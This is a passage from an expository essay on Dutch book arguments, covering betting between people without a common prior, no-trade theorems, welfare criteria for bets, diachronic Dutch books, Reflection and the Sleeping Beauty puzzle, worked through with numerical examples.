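But *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* argues that a rational player in her position would not offer to sell at that price. If all three hats match, all three players see a matching pair. If they all offer to sell and the bookmaker picks one at random, she has a one-in-three chance of making the sale. If the hats don't all match, she is the only player who sees a matching pair, so he is certain to buy from her. A sale is therefore evidence that she will have to pay out, and it should raise her credence that the hats don't all match from 1/2 back to 3/4. For her own sake, she should ask for at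 least $3, and at that price the bookmaker makes no profit. Selling at $2 would not help the group either. If the hats all match, another player will make the sale without her, and if they don't, her offer costs the group $2. Bovens and Rabinowicz blame the assumption that a person's credence is the price at which she will bet.

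## Traders who do not share a common prior

Ruth and Leo, whose credences in rain are 0.8 and 0.4, can also bet with each other. Suppose Leo sells Ruth a ticket for £0.60 that pays £1 if it rains. Ruth expects to gain 0.8 × £0.40 − 0.2 × £0.60 = £0.20. Leo expects to gain 0.6 × £0.60 − 0.4 × £0.40 = £0.20. But their combined gain is zero whether or not it rains.

Now suppose they need a broker to find each other, and he charges each of them £0.05.

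| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +£0.35 | −£0.65 |
| Leo | −£0.45 | +£0.55 |
| The pair together | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Each still expects to gain £0.15, although together they lose £0.10 whether or not it rains. Their payoffs are the same as if a bookmaker had bought the ticket from Leo for £0.55 and sold it to Ruth for £0.65.

It is not obvious whether the broker has exploited Ruth and Leo or done them a service. One way to tell is to see whether traders still want the bet after seeing their table. The trader with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails would presumably want her apple back once she saw that she lost in both states. Ruth and Leo would still want the bet, because each cares about only one row of their table. Each would have paid up to £0.20 for the introduction, so the broker seems to be selling them something they want, as an estate agent does.

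The bet can't be good for both Ruth and Leo at any single chance of rain. Ruth gains on average only if the chance is above 0.65, and Leo only if it is below 0.55. Between those values, both lose on average. Before Ruth pays, she might ask why Leo is so ready to sell.

### When the difference comes from information

Perhaps Ruth has read a weather forecast that Leo has not seen. Suppose that beforehand they agreed on these probabilities:

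| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Wet forecast | 4/15 | 1/15 |
| Fine forecast | 2/15 | 8/15 |

Leo's credence in rain is 4/15 + 2/15 = 0.4. Ruth has seen a wet forecast, so she ignores the second row, and her credence is 4/15 ÷ 5/15 = 0.8. If the forecast had been fine, her credence would have been 0.2.

Economists describe what a person knows with a partition of the states into cells. The person can tell which cell she is in, but can't tell apart the states within it. Ruth's partition has two cells, one for each row of the table, and Leo's has a single cell of all four states. A common prior is one initial probability distribution from which everyone's credences follow when each person learns which cell they are in. The distribution in the table is a common prior, even though Ruth and Leo now disagree about rain.

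Traders whose credences fit a common prior needn't have started from it. If Ruth had once thought that wet and fine forecasts were equally likely, she would still have reached a credence of 0.8 after a wet one. Hellman and Pintér (2024) make this point with a five-state example in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*. They conclude that we should start from people's credences after learning and ask whether a single prior could have produced them.

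With this common prior, Leo should turn the bet down. Ruth would pay £0.60 only after a wet forecast, so Leo can infer from her offer that she saw one. His credence rises to 0.8, which makes the ticket worth £0.80 to him. He no longer wants to sell it for £0.60, so the broker can't make a trade with either of them.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's credence in rain is 0.8. Then it is 0.8 in each of her cells that the two of them jointly regard as possible, so her prior must give rain an average probability of 0.8 across all those states. If it is also common knowledge that Leo's credence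 is 0.4, the same reasoning shows that his prior gives an average of 0.4 across the same states, so they cannot have the same prior.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, applied the idea to markets. Suppose traders with a common prior have already made every trade worth making, and then receive private news. The news can't give them a reason to trade again if their willingness to trade is common knowledge, because each would learn too much from the others' willingness. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge that this may seem surprising, because private news generally leaves people with different beliefs even when they started with the same ones.

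Some bets have nothing to do with belief, because people also trade to insure themselves or to enjoy the risk. When belief is the motive, different priors are one explanation. People with different priors have reason to bet before any news arrives, which makes it harder to tell what the news adds. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994) studies no-trade results for such people and relates their priors to whether we judge efficiency before anyone learns anything, once each person has private information, or once everything is known.

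### A trade that everyone expects to profit from

Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4. Ruth learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and thinks the two remaining possibilities are equally likely. Leo learns whether it is an outer card (1 or 4) or an inner card (2 or 3). He thinks the outer cards are equally likely, but if it is an inner card, he is sure it is the 2.

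Hellman and Pintér use these credences, without the cards, as an example of people who have no common prior. A prior that fits Ruth's credences must give 1 and 2 equal probabilities, and 3 and 4 equal probabilities. A prior that fits Leo's must give 1 and 4 equal probabilities, and 3 probability zero. A common prior would have to fit both, so 4 would also have probability zero, and therefore so would 1 and 2. This is impossible because one of the cards must come up.

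They also give a trade that both people like.

| Card | Ruth receives | Leo receives | Ruth expects | Leo expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | −£2 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| 2 | −£1 | £1 | £0.50 | £1 |
| 3 | £4 | −£4 | £0.50 | £1 |
| 4 | −£3 | £3 | £0.50 | £0.50 |

The payoffs add up to zero, yet whichever card the dealer has drawn, both traders expect to gain. Because this is true of every card, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, and neither can learn anything from the other's acceptance. A broker could charge each of them 10p and they would still accept, together losing 20p whatever the card.

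For any finite number of states, a common prior exists if and only if there is no zero-sum trade that every party expects to profit from in every state. Hellman and Pintér credit this general theorem to Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis and to independent work by Yossi Feinberg.

Half of the proof is short. If Ruth and Leo had a common prior and both always expected to profit from a trade, each would have a positive average payoff under that prior. But Leo's payoff is Ruth's with the sign reversed, so both averages can't be positive.

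The other half uses geometry. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) shows that a person's possible priors are all the weighted averages of the credences she might have after learning her cell. For Ruth, these are the mixtures of her "low" and "high" credences. Under every such mixture, she gains £0.50 on average from the trade in the table. Under every mixture of Leo's possible credences, she loses between £0.50 and £1 on average. So Ruth and Leo have no possible prior in common. Conversely, if two sets of priors have no member in common, a flat boundary separates them, as in Pettigrew's proof, and the direction of that boundary gives a trade that one person always values above zero and the other always values below zero. Samet extends the argument to more than two people.

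With the forecast table, nobody can design such a trade. Leo can't tell which forecast Ruth saw, so he expects to lose the average of what she expects to gain after each one.

### Money pumps against a group

Hellman and Pintér connect this theorem to money pumps. They imagine an uninformed outsider with some probability distribution over the states. They call that distribution a multiplayer money pump if there are bets, one for each person, such that nobody ever expects to lose but the group loses money on average according to the outsider's distribution. They prove that every distribution is either a common prior or a multiplayer money pump.

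This definition uses an expected loss, which the traders can sometimes dispute. Suppose Ruth and Leo have the forecast table as their common prior, and an outsider thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. He can buy a £1 ticket on rain from Leo for £0.40 and expect to gain £0.10. That makes his distribution a multiplayer money pump, but Leo can reply that the outsider is wrong about the rain. This reply is not enough if the group has no common prior. Every distribution is then a multiplayer money pump, and a single trade with a small fee, like the one with the cards, loses the group money in every state.

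The paper also shows that a "common prior" can be a very weak condition. Suppose a match will take place on Saturday or Sunday, and Ruth and Leo will both know which. They agree that the chance of rain on Saturday is 0.5, but for Sunday she says 0.8 and he says 0.4. A prior that gives Saturday probability 1 is consistent with both their beliefs, because it gives no weight to the day they disagree about. The theorem then rules out any trade that both would expect to profit from whichever day the match is on. But if the match is on Sunday, they will both be willing to bet on whether it rains.

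Hellman and Pintér therefore define a universal common prior, which must give some probability to every set of states that the parties could all be certain they were in. Such a prior exists exactly when the parties can never be commonly certain that everyone expects to profit from some trade. A strong common prior must give some probability to everything that any one person might learn. It exists exactly when no trade is possible on which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. All these results are for finitely many states. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) deals with infinitely many, where a common prior that gives weight to everything may not be an ordinary probability distribution.

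None of this proves that rational people must have a common prior. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that real people can foresee that they will go on disagreeing, which people with a common prior cannot. Deciding whether that makes them irrational requires an argument that entire priors should be the same, and the post says such arguments are hard to find. Some people simply declare that beliefs should differ only because of different information, while others see no reason why two coherent people should have started with the same prior.

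### Joint coherence

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, derive the common prior from the assumption that a group should not let an observer use it as a money pump.

One example is a game in which Ruth picks a row and Leo picks a column. Each cell lists Ruth's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
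| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Ruth will pick top if she expects Leo to pick right, and bottom if she expects him to pick left. Leo will pick left if he expects Ruth to pick top, and right if he expects her to pick bottom. Each choice is best given some belief about the other player, so neither player is incoherent when considered alone.

An observer can treat their choices as offers to bet. If Ruth picks top, she must think it at least as good as middle, so she should accept a deal in which she receives what top pays and hands over what middle would have paid. Suppose the observer makes such a deal for each option passed up, with Ruth unless she picks middle and with Leo unless he picks centre. If they pick top and left, Ruth receives 0 twice and hands over 5 and 7, so she loses 12. Leo receives 7 twice and hands over 5 and 0, so he gains 9. The observer makes 3 in this corner and in every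 other, 1 if only Ruth picks middle or only Leo picks centre, and nothing if both do, so the observer can never lose.

Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if it gives an observer no way to profit from the players without risk. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part, and no player expects to gain by doing something else. Because a single distribution supports everyone's choices, the players behave as if they had a common prior. Aumann assumed a common prior to defend correlated equilibrium, but Nau and McCardle need only the rule against group losses. They also point out that players can each believe they will outguess the other if they tie their moves to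 events about which their priors differ.

The rule against group losses is a strong assumption. If Ruth and Leo pick top and left, he wins 7 in the game and another 9 from the observer, and he has no obvious reason to mind that she lost more than he won. Like the Dutch book against a couple, the argument is persuasive mainly when the players share their losses.

### Odds are not always beliefs

The prices at which Ruth and Leo trade have so far revealed their credences, but Nau argues that prices do not do this in general. His paper *The incoherence of agreeing to disagree* reinterprets the theorems of Aumann and of Milgrom and Stokey as results about betting odds, and he explains the idea in his *Research Summary* (1998). Like the traveller at the bus stop, people set betting prices that reflect their need for money as well as their credences, and Nau adds that this need may depend on whether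 the event happens.

Suppose that Ruth sells umbrellas, that Leo sells ice cream, and that both have credence 0.5 in rain. Leo is short of money when it rains, so a pound is then worth twice as much to him as it is in dry weather. The most he will pay for a small ticket that pays £1 if it rains is

(0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = £0.67.

Ruth is short of money when it stays dry, and by the same reasoning she will sell the ticket for anything above £0.33. The traders agree about the weather, but their prices differ because each wants to insure against a bad day. A bookmaker who takes these prices for credences will wrongly think that they disagree. *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) uses the standard finance term "risk-neutral probabilities" for these products of probability and the marginal value of money.

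The opposite can happen too, and people who disagree may quote the same odds. Return to credences of 0.8 for Ruth and 0.4 for Leo. Suppose each has £120, and the value of an extra pound to each of them is inversely proportional to their wealth, so that it halves when their wealth doubles. If Ruth buys 100 tickets from Leo at £0.60, she will have £160 if it rains and £60 if it stays dry, while he will have £80 or £180. An extra pound in the rain is now worth only 3/8 as much to her as an extra pound in the dry, so her price for another ticket is

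(0.8 × 3/8) ÷ (0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2) = £0.60.

Leo's price is also £0.60, because an extra pound is now worth 2.25 times as much to him if it rains as if it stays dry. They stop trading, although neither has changed their credence in rain. An observer who knows only their prices will wrongly conclude that they share a credence of 0.6.

Nau therefore thinks that assuming a common prior means assuming that people have already traded until their odds agree. On this reading, the no-trade theorems do not show whether their true beliefs agree. He also notes that the theorems concern the credences people have today, conditional on news they might get tomorrow. When the news arrives, their actual credences may differ from the ones they planned, which gives them a new reason to trade.

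If the broker charges the umbrella seller and the ice-cream seller 5p each to arrange a ticket at £0.50, they together lose £0.10 in every state, just as Ruth and Leo did. Yet both sellers are better off, and they have no disagreement to exploit. We therefore can't tell from a pair's total whether the broker has helped them to insure themselves or to gamble.

### Who is harmed

Under the Pareto principle, economists usually call a trade an improvement if nobody involved objects to it and somebody prefers it. The bet on rain meets this standard. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin doubted that such agreement always counts for much, since people may agree on an option only because their disagreements cancel out. For example, two villagers might both support a new road, one because she wants more visitors and thinks it will bring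 them, the other because he wants fewer and thinks it will take them elsewhere. They disagree about both the road's effects and what would be good for the village. Ruth and Leo's agreement to bet is similar, since they want opposite weather and each expects to get it.

Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a condition to the Pareto principle. As before, everyone affected must prefer the trade given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it. The distribution needn't be correct, and nobody has to believe it.

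Ruth and Leo's bet fails this test. If the chance of rain is *p* and the price is £0.60, she gains *p* − 0.6 pounds on average and he gains 0.6 − *p*, so no value of *p* makes both gains positive. The trade between the umbrella seller and the ice-cream seller passes, because both gain if *p* is 0.5. It would also pass if they disagreed a little about the weather, so the test doesn't rule out every trade between people with different beliefs. When a trade fails, the parties' agreement is not enough to show that the trade is an improvement, but the trade isn't necessarily harmful.

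Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion that lets an outsider condemn an allocation without knowing whose beliefs are right. The outsider considers every mixture of the parties' beliefs, here every chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.8, and condemns the allocation only if it is inefficient under all of them. Their opening story is about two economists who bet on what a pillow contains. They have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, so it is destroyed whoever wins.

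The broker's £0.10 is like the pillow if it pays for time and equipment that he could have used for something else. The bet then has a real cost whatever the chance of rain. At a chance of 0.7, Ruth gains £0.05 on average and Leo loses £0.15, so both would do better to cancel the bet and have Leo give her £0.10. If the fee is pure profit, nothing is wasted, because the broker has the money. If he counts as one of the parties, the three of them together break even.

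A large bet can be inefficient even without a fee, because it exposes both people to risk. For Ruth's purchase of 100 tickets, we can calculate the guaranteed sum that each person would value as much as their side of the bet.

| Chance of rain | Ruth | Leo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | £89 | £130 | £219 |
| 0.6 | £108 | £111 | £219 |
| 0.8 | £132 | £94 | £226 |

Together they own £240. So for each of these chances, and any in between, they could divide the £240 in a way that both would prefer to the bet if they accepted that chance. The bet therefore fails the criterion. Yet Ruth has exchanged £120 for something worth £132 by her own credence of 0.8, and Leo has exchanged £120 for something worth £130 by his credence of 0.4.

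Ruth and Leo have a good reply to the criterion, which is that the division that beats the bet depends on the chance of rain. If the chance is 0.8, Ruth must get about £132 to be as well off as with the bet. If it is 0.4, Leo must get £130, and the two sums add up to more than they own together. So an outsider who doesn't know the chance of rain can't name a division that would certainly be better for both. He doesn't claim to know more about the weather than Ruth does, and she never asked for his protection. If he simply bans the bet, each keeps £120, and if Ruth is right about the rain, the ban has cost her the equivalent of £12.

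Other reasons to allow such bets don't depend on how Ruth and Leo fare. A person who stands to lose money has an incentive to check the forecast, and other people can learn from the price. A farmer who has no time to study the weather may find the £0.60 price useful, even though, by Nau's argument, it mixes beliefs about rain with the value of money.

Regulators who wanted to ban bets but allow insurance would face the same difficulty. They can see a ticket's price and payoffs, but they would need to know about the umbrella seller's business to tell that she is insuring herself. If she is also more confident of dry weather than the ice-cream seller is, the same ticket is partly insurance and partly a bet. A ban based on the ticket's form would stop both insurance and bets.

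The defence is weaker when people don't understand what they are buying, or when someone else bears the loss.

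## One person whose credences change between bets

Suppose that Ruth disagrees with her later self instead of with Leo. On Friday she has credence 0.8 that it will rain on Sunday, and she knows that by Saturday her credence will be 0.4. The bookmaker sells her a £1 ticket on rain for £0.75 on Friday and buys it back for £0.45 on Saturday. She expects to gain from each trade when she makes it, but she loses £0.30 whether or not it rains, as Ruth and Leo did together. Miller credits Christensen with the general point that any book against one person over time becomes a book against two people if we replace her later self with somebody else who has the later self's credences.

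Ruth and Leo lost £0.30 between them, but here Ruth bears the whole loss herself. Whether this loss shows that she is irrational depends on why her credence falls and on how the bookmaker knew that it would.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes someone who in the morning has credence 1/2 that the organisers will cancel the cricket. Storm clouds gather, and by lunchtime her credence is 3/4. A bookmaker who had foreseen this could have bought a ticket paying £1 on cancellation from her for £0.50 in the morning and sold her one for £0.75 at lunchtime, making £0.25 for certain. Since it isn't irrational to change her credence in response to the clouds, Mahtani allows the bookmaker to look up a person's current credences at any time, but not her future ones.

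### Why learning is not a fault

Now suppose that on Friday Ruth doesn't know what Saturday's forecast will be. She has credence 0.8 that it will be wet, which would raise her credence in rain to 0.9, and credence 0.2 that it will be fine, which would lower it to 0.4. The average of her possible later credences is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80,

which is her credence today. If the bookmaker sells her a ticket for £0.75 on Friday, he can buy it back at a profit after a fine forecast. After a wet one she will want at least £0.90 for it, so he must either pay that or risk owing her £1.

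No cleverer set of trades will help him. On Saturday she accepts only trades with an expected payoff of zero or more by her credences that day. The average of those expected payoffs over the two forecasts, weighted by her Friday credences, is therefore also zero or more. So the whole set of trades is worth its price by her Friday credences and, because those credences are coherent, cannot guarantee her a loss.

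If she instead expected her credence to be 0.5 after a wet forecast and 0.4 after a fine one, the bookmaker could sell her the ticket for £0.75 on Friday and buy it back for £0.55 on Saturday, whatever the forecast. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove the general result for a bookmaker who bets only on the state, here rain or no rain. He can arrange a book that does not depend on chance if and only if the person's present credence is not a weighted average of the credences she might have next. For a single claim such as rain, this means that to avoid such a book, her present credence must lie between the lowest and the highest of them.

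If Ruth is sure that her credence in rain will drop from 0.8 to 0.4, she fails this test. If she expects evidence to lower it, she already has reason to think there is strong evidence against rain, and she should lower her credence on Friday. If she expects something other than evidence to lower it, she has a different problem, which the case of Delia below illustrates.

### Planning to update in the wrong way

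A bookmaker who can also sell tickets on the forecast can exploit more people. The usual rule for learning is conditionalization. Once you learn E and nothing else, your credence in A should equal your earlier credence in A given E, which is your earlier credence that A and E are both true divided by your earlier credence in E. David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against anyone who plans to update differently, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

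Suppose Ruth has credence 0.5 in a wet forecast and credence 0.4 in a wet forecast followed by rain. Her credence in rain given a wet forecast is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. But she thinks forecasters exaggerate, and she plans to raise her credence in rain only to 0.6 if she hears a wet forecast. Her conditional credence should already have reflected that belief about forecasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four bets. With Ruth's numbers, she buys three tickets on Friday and sells a fourth on Saturday if the forecast is wet.

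| Ticket | Fine forecast | Wet forecast, then rain | Wet forecast, then dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for £0.40: pays £1 on a wet forecast and rain | −£0.40 | +£0.60 | −£0.40 |
| Buys for £0.40: pays £0.80 on a fine forecast | +£0.40 | −£0.40 | −£0.40 |
| Buys for £0.10: pays £0.20 on a wet forecast | −£0.10 | +£0.10 | +£0.10 |
| Sells for £0.60 on Saturday: pays £1 on rain | No trade | −£0.40 | +£0.60 |
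| Total | −£0.10 | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Every price is fair by her credences at the time. The first two tickets together amount to buying a £1 ticket on rain for £0.80, with her money back if the forecast is fine. After a wet forecast she sells that ticket for £0.60, losing £0.20. Without the third ticket, she would lose nothing after a fine forecast. The third ticket spreads the loss so that she loses the same amount whichever forecast comes. If she had planned to overreact to a wet forecast, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet.

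Ruth would also calculate on Friday that her plan costs her £0.10 on average, because there is a 0.5 chance that she will sell for £0.60 something that on Friday she values at £0.80 given a wet forecast. The three Friday tickets cost her nothing on average, but they turn an expected loss into a sure one. The bookmaker makes money because Ruth would interpret a wet forecast differently on Saturday than she does on Friday. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that someone who conditionalizes is safe from such books.

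The bookmaker can construct the Dutch book only if Ruth has a plan for changing her credences. If she has no idea how she will react to a wet forecast, he doesn't know on Friday which tickets to sell. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument therefore shows only that people should not commit themselves in advance to a rule other than conditionalization, not that they must conditionalize. If Ruth has a definite plan but might not follow it, the bookmaker can add a side bet that he wins when she departs from it.

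The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another, and one of them must arrive. The encyclopedia reports Gallow's result that otherwise even people who conditionalize can face a sure loss. Suppose a dealer draws one of three cards, and Ruth thinks 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. He will then tell her, truthfully, either that it isn't the 1 or that it isn't the 3. Whichever she learns, conditionalizing on it raises her credence in the 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookmaker buys a ticket from her beforehand for £0.35 that pays £1 if the card is the 2, and sells her an identical one afterwards for £0.48, so she is certain to lose £0.13.

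Her mistake is to conditionalize on what the dealer told her and ignore that he chose to tell her that. If the card is the 2, both of the things he might say are true, but he says only one of them. Suppose he picks at random in that case. Across all deals, he will then say "not the 3" half the time, and the card will be the 2 in a third of those cases. So when she hears "not the 3", her credence in the 2 should stay at 1/3.

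### Expecting to be drunk

In Mahtani's example, Delia thinks her credence may change for a reason unrelated to evidence. At the start of an evening out, she has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she will be drunk by ten o'clock and will then have credence 0.9. She doesn't regard this as a reason to think kebabs are healthier, so her present credence, conditional on her later having credence 0.9, is still 0.7.

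Delia violates a principle called Reflection, which requires that, on the supposition that your future credence in a claim will be *r*, your present credence in it is also *r*. In 1984 van Fraassen showed that anyone who violates it is open to a sure loss. Against Delia, the bookmaker uses three bets:

- At the start of the evening, she pays £0.04 for a ticket that pays £0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9.
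- At the same time, she sells him a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for £0.70, on the understanding that the sale is off unless her credence at ten is 0.9.
- At ten, if her credence is 0.9, she buys a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for £0.90.

If her credence doesn't reach 0.9, she loses £0.04 on the first ticket and nothing else happens. If it does, she gains £0.16 on that ticket but loses £0.20 by buying for £0.90 what she sold for £0.70, so she again loses £0.04 overall. As in Ruth's case, this is the average cost of the later trade by her earlier credences, which gave her a 20% chance of overpaying by £0.20.

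But it is hard to see what Delia should change. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to treat the news that she will be drunk and enthusiastic as evidence about nutrition. In William Talbott's more ordinary example, a woman is almost certain that she had spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, so in a year's time, when she has forgotten, her credence that she had it on that date will probably be 0.1. It would be silly of her to lower her credence now. In Christensen's example, someone has taken a drug that will shortly convince him that he can fly. All three would be unreasonable to trust their later credences, and Delia would do better to make sure she can't bet while drunk.

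Sober Delia and drunk Delia are in much the same position as Christensen and his wife, which is why he rejects arguments based on Dutch books made over time. But that also means giving up the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, though he accepts conditionalization itself as a rule. Other philosophers have looked for a principle that would keep the argument against Ruth but exclude the one against Delia.

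### Separating the good books from the bad

Such a principle is hard to find because the two books work so similarly. Mahtani invents a science student, Fred, who will get carried away if his experiment succeeds, and gives him the same numbers as Delia. He loses £0.04 by the same arithmetic, though his book is used to argue for conditionalization and Delia's is used to argue for Reflection.

"Distorted Reflection" (Briggs 2009) distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Briggs defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that loses money in every possible world where the person's credences would make the bets acceptable to her. To reveal incoherence, the bets must also lose in worlds where her credences are different. The 0.8-apple tickets on heads and tails pass this test, since anyone who pays one apple for both loses 0.2 apples, whatever they believe. Delia's bets fail it, because she can make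 money if she holds all three but stays sober. Her credence is then still 0.7 and the second bet is off. If kebabs are healthy, she gains £0.10 on the third bet and loses £0.04 on the first, a net gain of £0.06. Briggs concludes that Delia merely suspects herself of future incoherence.

Mahtani objects that Ruth's plan would escape too if "possible world" had its usual meaning. In a world where the forecast is fine and it stays dry, but Ruth has sold the fourth ticket anyway, she makes £0.60 on that ticket and loses £0.10 on the others. Briggs avoids this result by using a narrower set of worlds, in which whatever evidence the person gains is true. Mahtani has argued elsewhere that this definition counts some people who only doubt themselves as incoherent.

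Mahtani bases her own test on logical consistency. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but not inconsistent, because "pencil" and "fish" could have had meanings that made the sentence true. Someone who also believes that some pencil is not a fish is inconsistent, because no meanings for those words would make both sentences true. Likewise, a person is incoherent under Mahtani's test if and only if they would accept as fair some set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The bookmaker may see the person's credences and the logical form of each claim, but he doesn't know what the non-logical words mean.

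Suppose a man has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all of them are. If he buys a ticket on each claim that pays £1 if the claim is true, at prices matching his credences, he spends £1.10 and gets back £1. He would lose the same amount whatever "whales" meant, because exactly one of the two claims must be true. Every violation of the probability axioms allows a sure loss of this kind.

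Delia passes Mahtani's test. The bookmaker can look up her credence at ten and decide whether to offer the third bet. But the first two bets are about the sentence "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9", and he doesn't know what that sentence means. If "credence" meant something half as large, the sentence would be false even when the number he looks up is 0.9. The second bet would then be off while the third went ahead, and she would gain £0.06 if kebabs are healthy. A person who is unsure of her own present credences passes for the same reason. This is welcome, because without the test the bookmaker could make money for certain from anyone who doesn't know her own credences exactly, by looking up her credence and betting her that it has the value he found.

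Whatever "the forecast is wet" means, Ruth learns it if and only if the tickets pay on it. So she loses under every interpretation, provided the bookmaker is allowed to know on Friday that she plans to move to 0.6. Mahtani leaves open whether he is, because she worries about cases of forgetting. A man who had meatballs for dinner is certain of it tonight, but in a year he may give it credence 0.1 even though he has learned nothing that counts against it. He has violated conditionalization but seems coherent. Perhaps conditionalization should apply only to people who gain evidence and lose none. If so, the bookmaker should be allowed to know only how Ruth would respond to a wet forecast if she remembered everything else.

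Mahtani acknowledges in a note that the test has an awkward consequence. The claim that there are at least two things contains only logical words, so reinterpretation can't make it false. Someone with credence 0.6 in it will sell a £1 ticket on it for £0.60 and lose £0.40 under every interpretation. She would be deluded, but it is odd to call her incoherent. Mahtani could avoid this consequence by limiting what the bookmaker knows about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Pust has made a more damaging objection. He argues that Mahtani's account of logical form is too narrow, and that on a better account the Dutch books against self-doubters and against Delia succeed after all.

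Pettigrew has suggested a simpler distinction. Reflection is a rule about a person's credences at one time, whereas the book against Delia uses her credences at two times. He thinks the book shows that she is at fault for planning not to conditionalize, rather than for violating Reflection. According to the encyclopedia, however, people who violate Reflection can face a sure loss whether or not they have adopted any rule for updating.

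Simon Huttegger, who doesn't try to sort the Dutch books, accepts that Delia falls short of an ideal of consistency over time, but says that in bad circumstances falling short may be the most rational option. This seems the most natural description of her case. The fault in how her credences will develop over the evening comes after the drinks, and she can't correct it at seven o'clock by adopting the wrong credence early.

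### What the bookmaker may know

Suppose a bookmaker has seen how a fair coin landed and a bettor, whom Mahtani calls Betty, has not. The bookmaker can always beat her by selling her a ticket on heads only when the coin has landed tails. To exclude such cases, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed that a Dutch book counts against a person only if the bookmaker needs no information that she lacks. Gustafsson proposes a similar condition for money pumps.

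He developed the rule for the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin, then wake her briefly on Monday if it lands heads, or on Monday and Tuesday if tails. When she wakes, she can't remember any earlier waking or tell what day it is. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be at that point. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

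In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) retells Hitchcock's example against the thirder. On Sunday she pays £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on heads. On Monday, when her credence in tails is 2/3, she pays £20 for a ticket that pays £30 on tails. She has paid £35 and will get back £30 however the coin landed.

To do this, the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. If he didn't know the day either, he would make the same offer at every waking, and after tails she would buy the second ticket twice. She would pay £55 in total and collect £60. If he does know the day, and Beauty knows that he makes the offer only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails falls to 1/2, the ticket is worth £15 to her, and she turns it down.

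Hitchcock's book against the halfer doesn't have this weakness. On Sunday, Beauty pays £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on tails. At every waking, she pays £10 for a ticket that pays £20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 on the Sunday bet and gains £10 at her one waking. If it lands tails, she gains £15 on the Sunday bet and loses £10 at each of her two wakings. She loses £5 overall either way. The bookmaker could go through the experiment with her, sleeping and forgetting as she does.

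But whether she accepts the second ticket depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what is likely given that one does them. A halfer who follows the evidential theory can infer from buying now that, if the coin landed tails, she buys on the other day too. So she weighs a gain of £10 after heads against a loss of £20 after tails, and refuses. Kai Draper and Joel Pust used this point against Hitchcock, and Briggs later proved that, if Beauty always has the same information when she wakes, evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books.

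Conitzer found a Dutch book against people who use the evidential theory, whether they are halfers or thirders. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days and forgets Monday's waking. A first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she buys a £20 ticket that pays £42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a £24 ticket that pays £33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

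| Second coin | She pays | She collects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | £20 + £24 | £42 | −£2 |
| Opposite | £20 + £24 + £24 | £33 + £33 | −£2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and Tuesday's room is grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room is black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. By the causal theory, the ticket is worth 2/3 × £33 = £22, and she refuses to pay £24. By the evidential theory, buying it is a sign that she also buys in the black room. If the coin says "opposite", she will gain £9 twice. If it says "grey", she will lose £24 once. On average she expects

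2/3 × £18 − 1/3 × £24 = £4,

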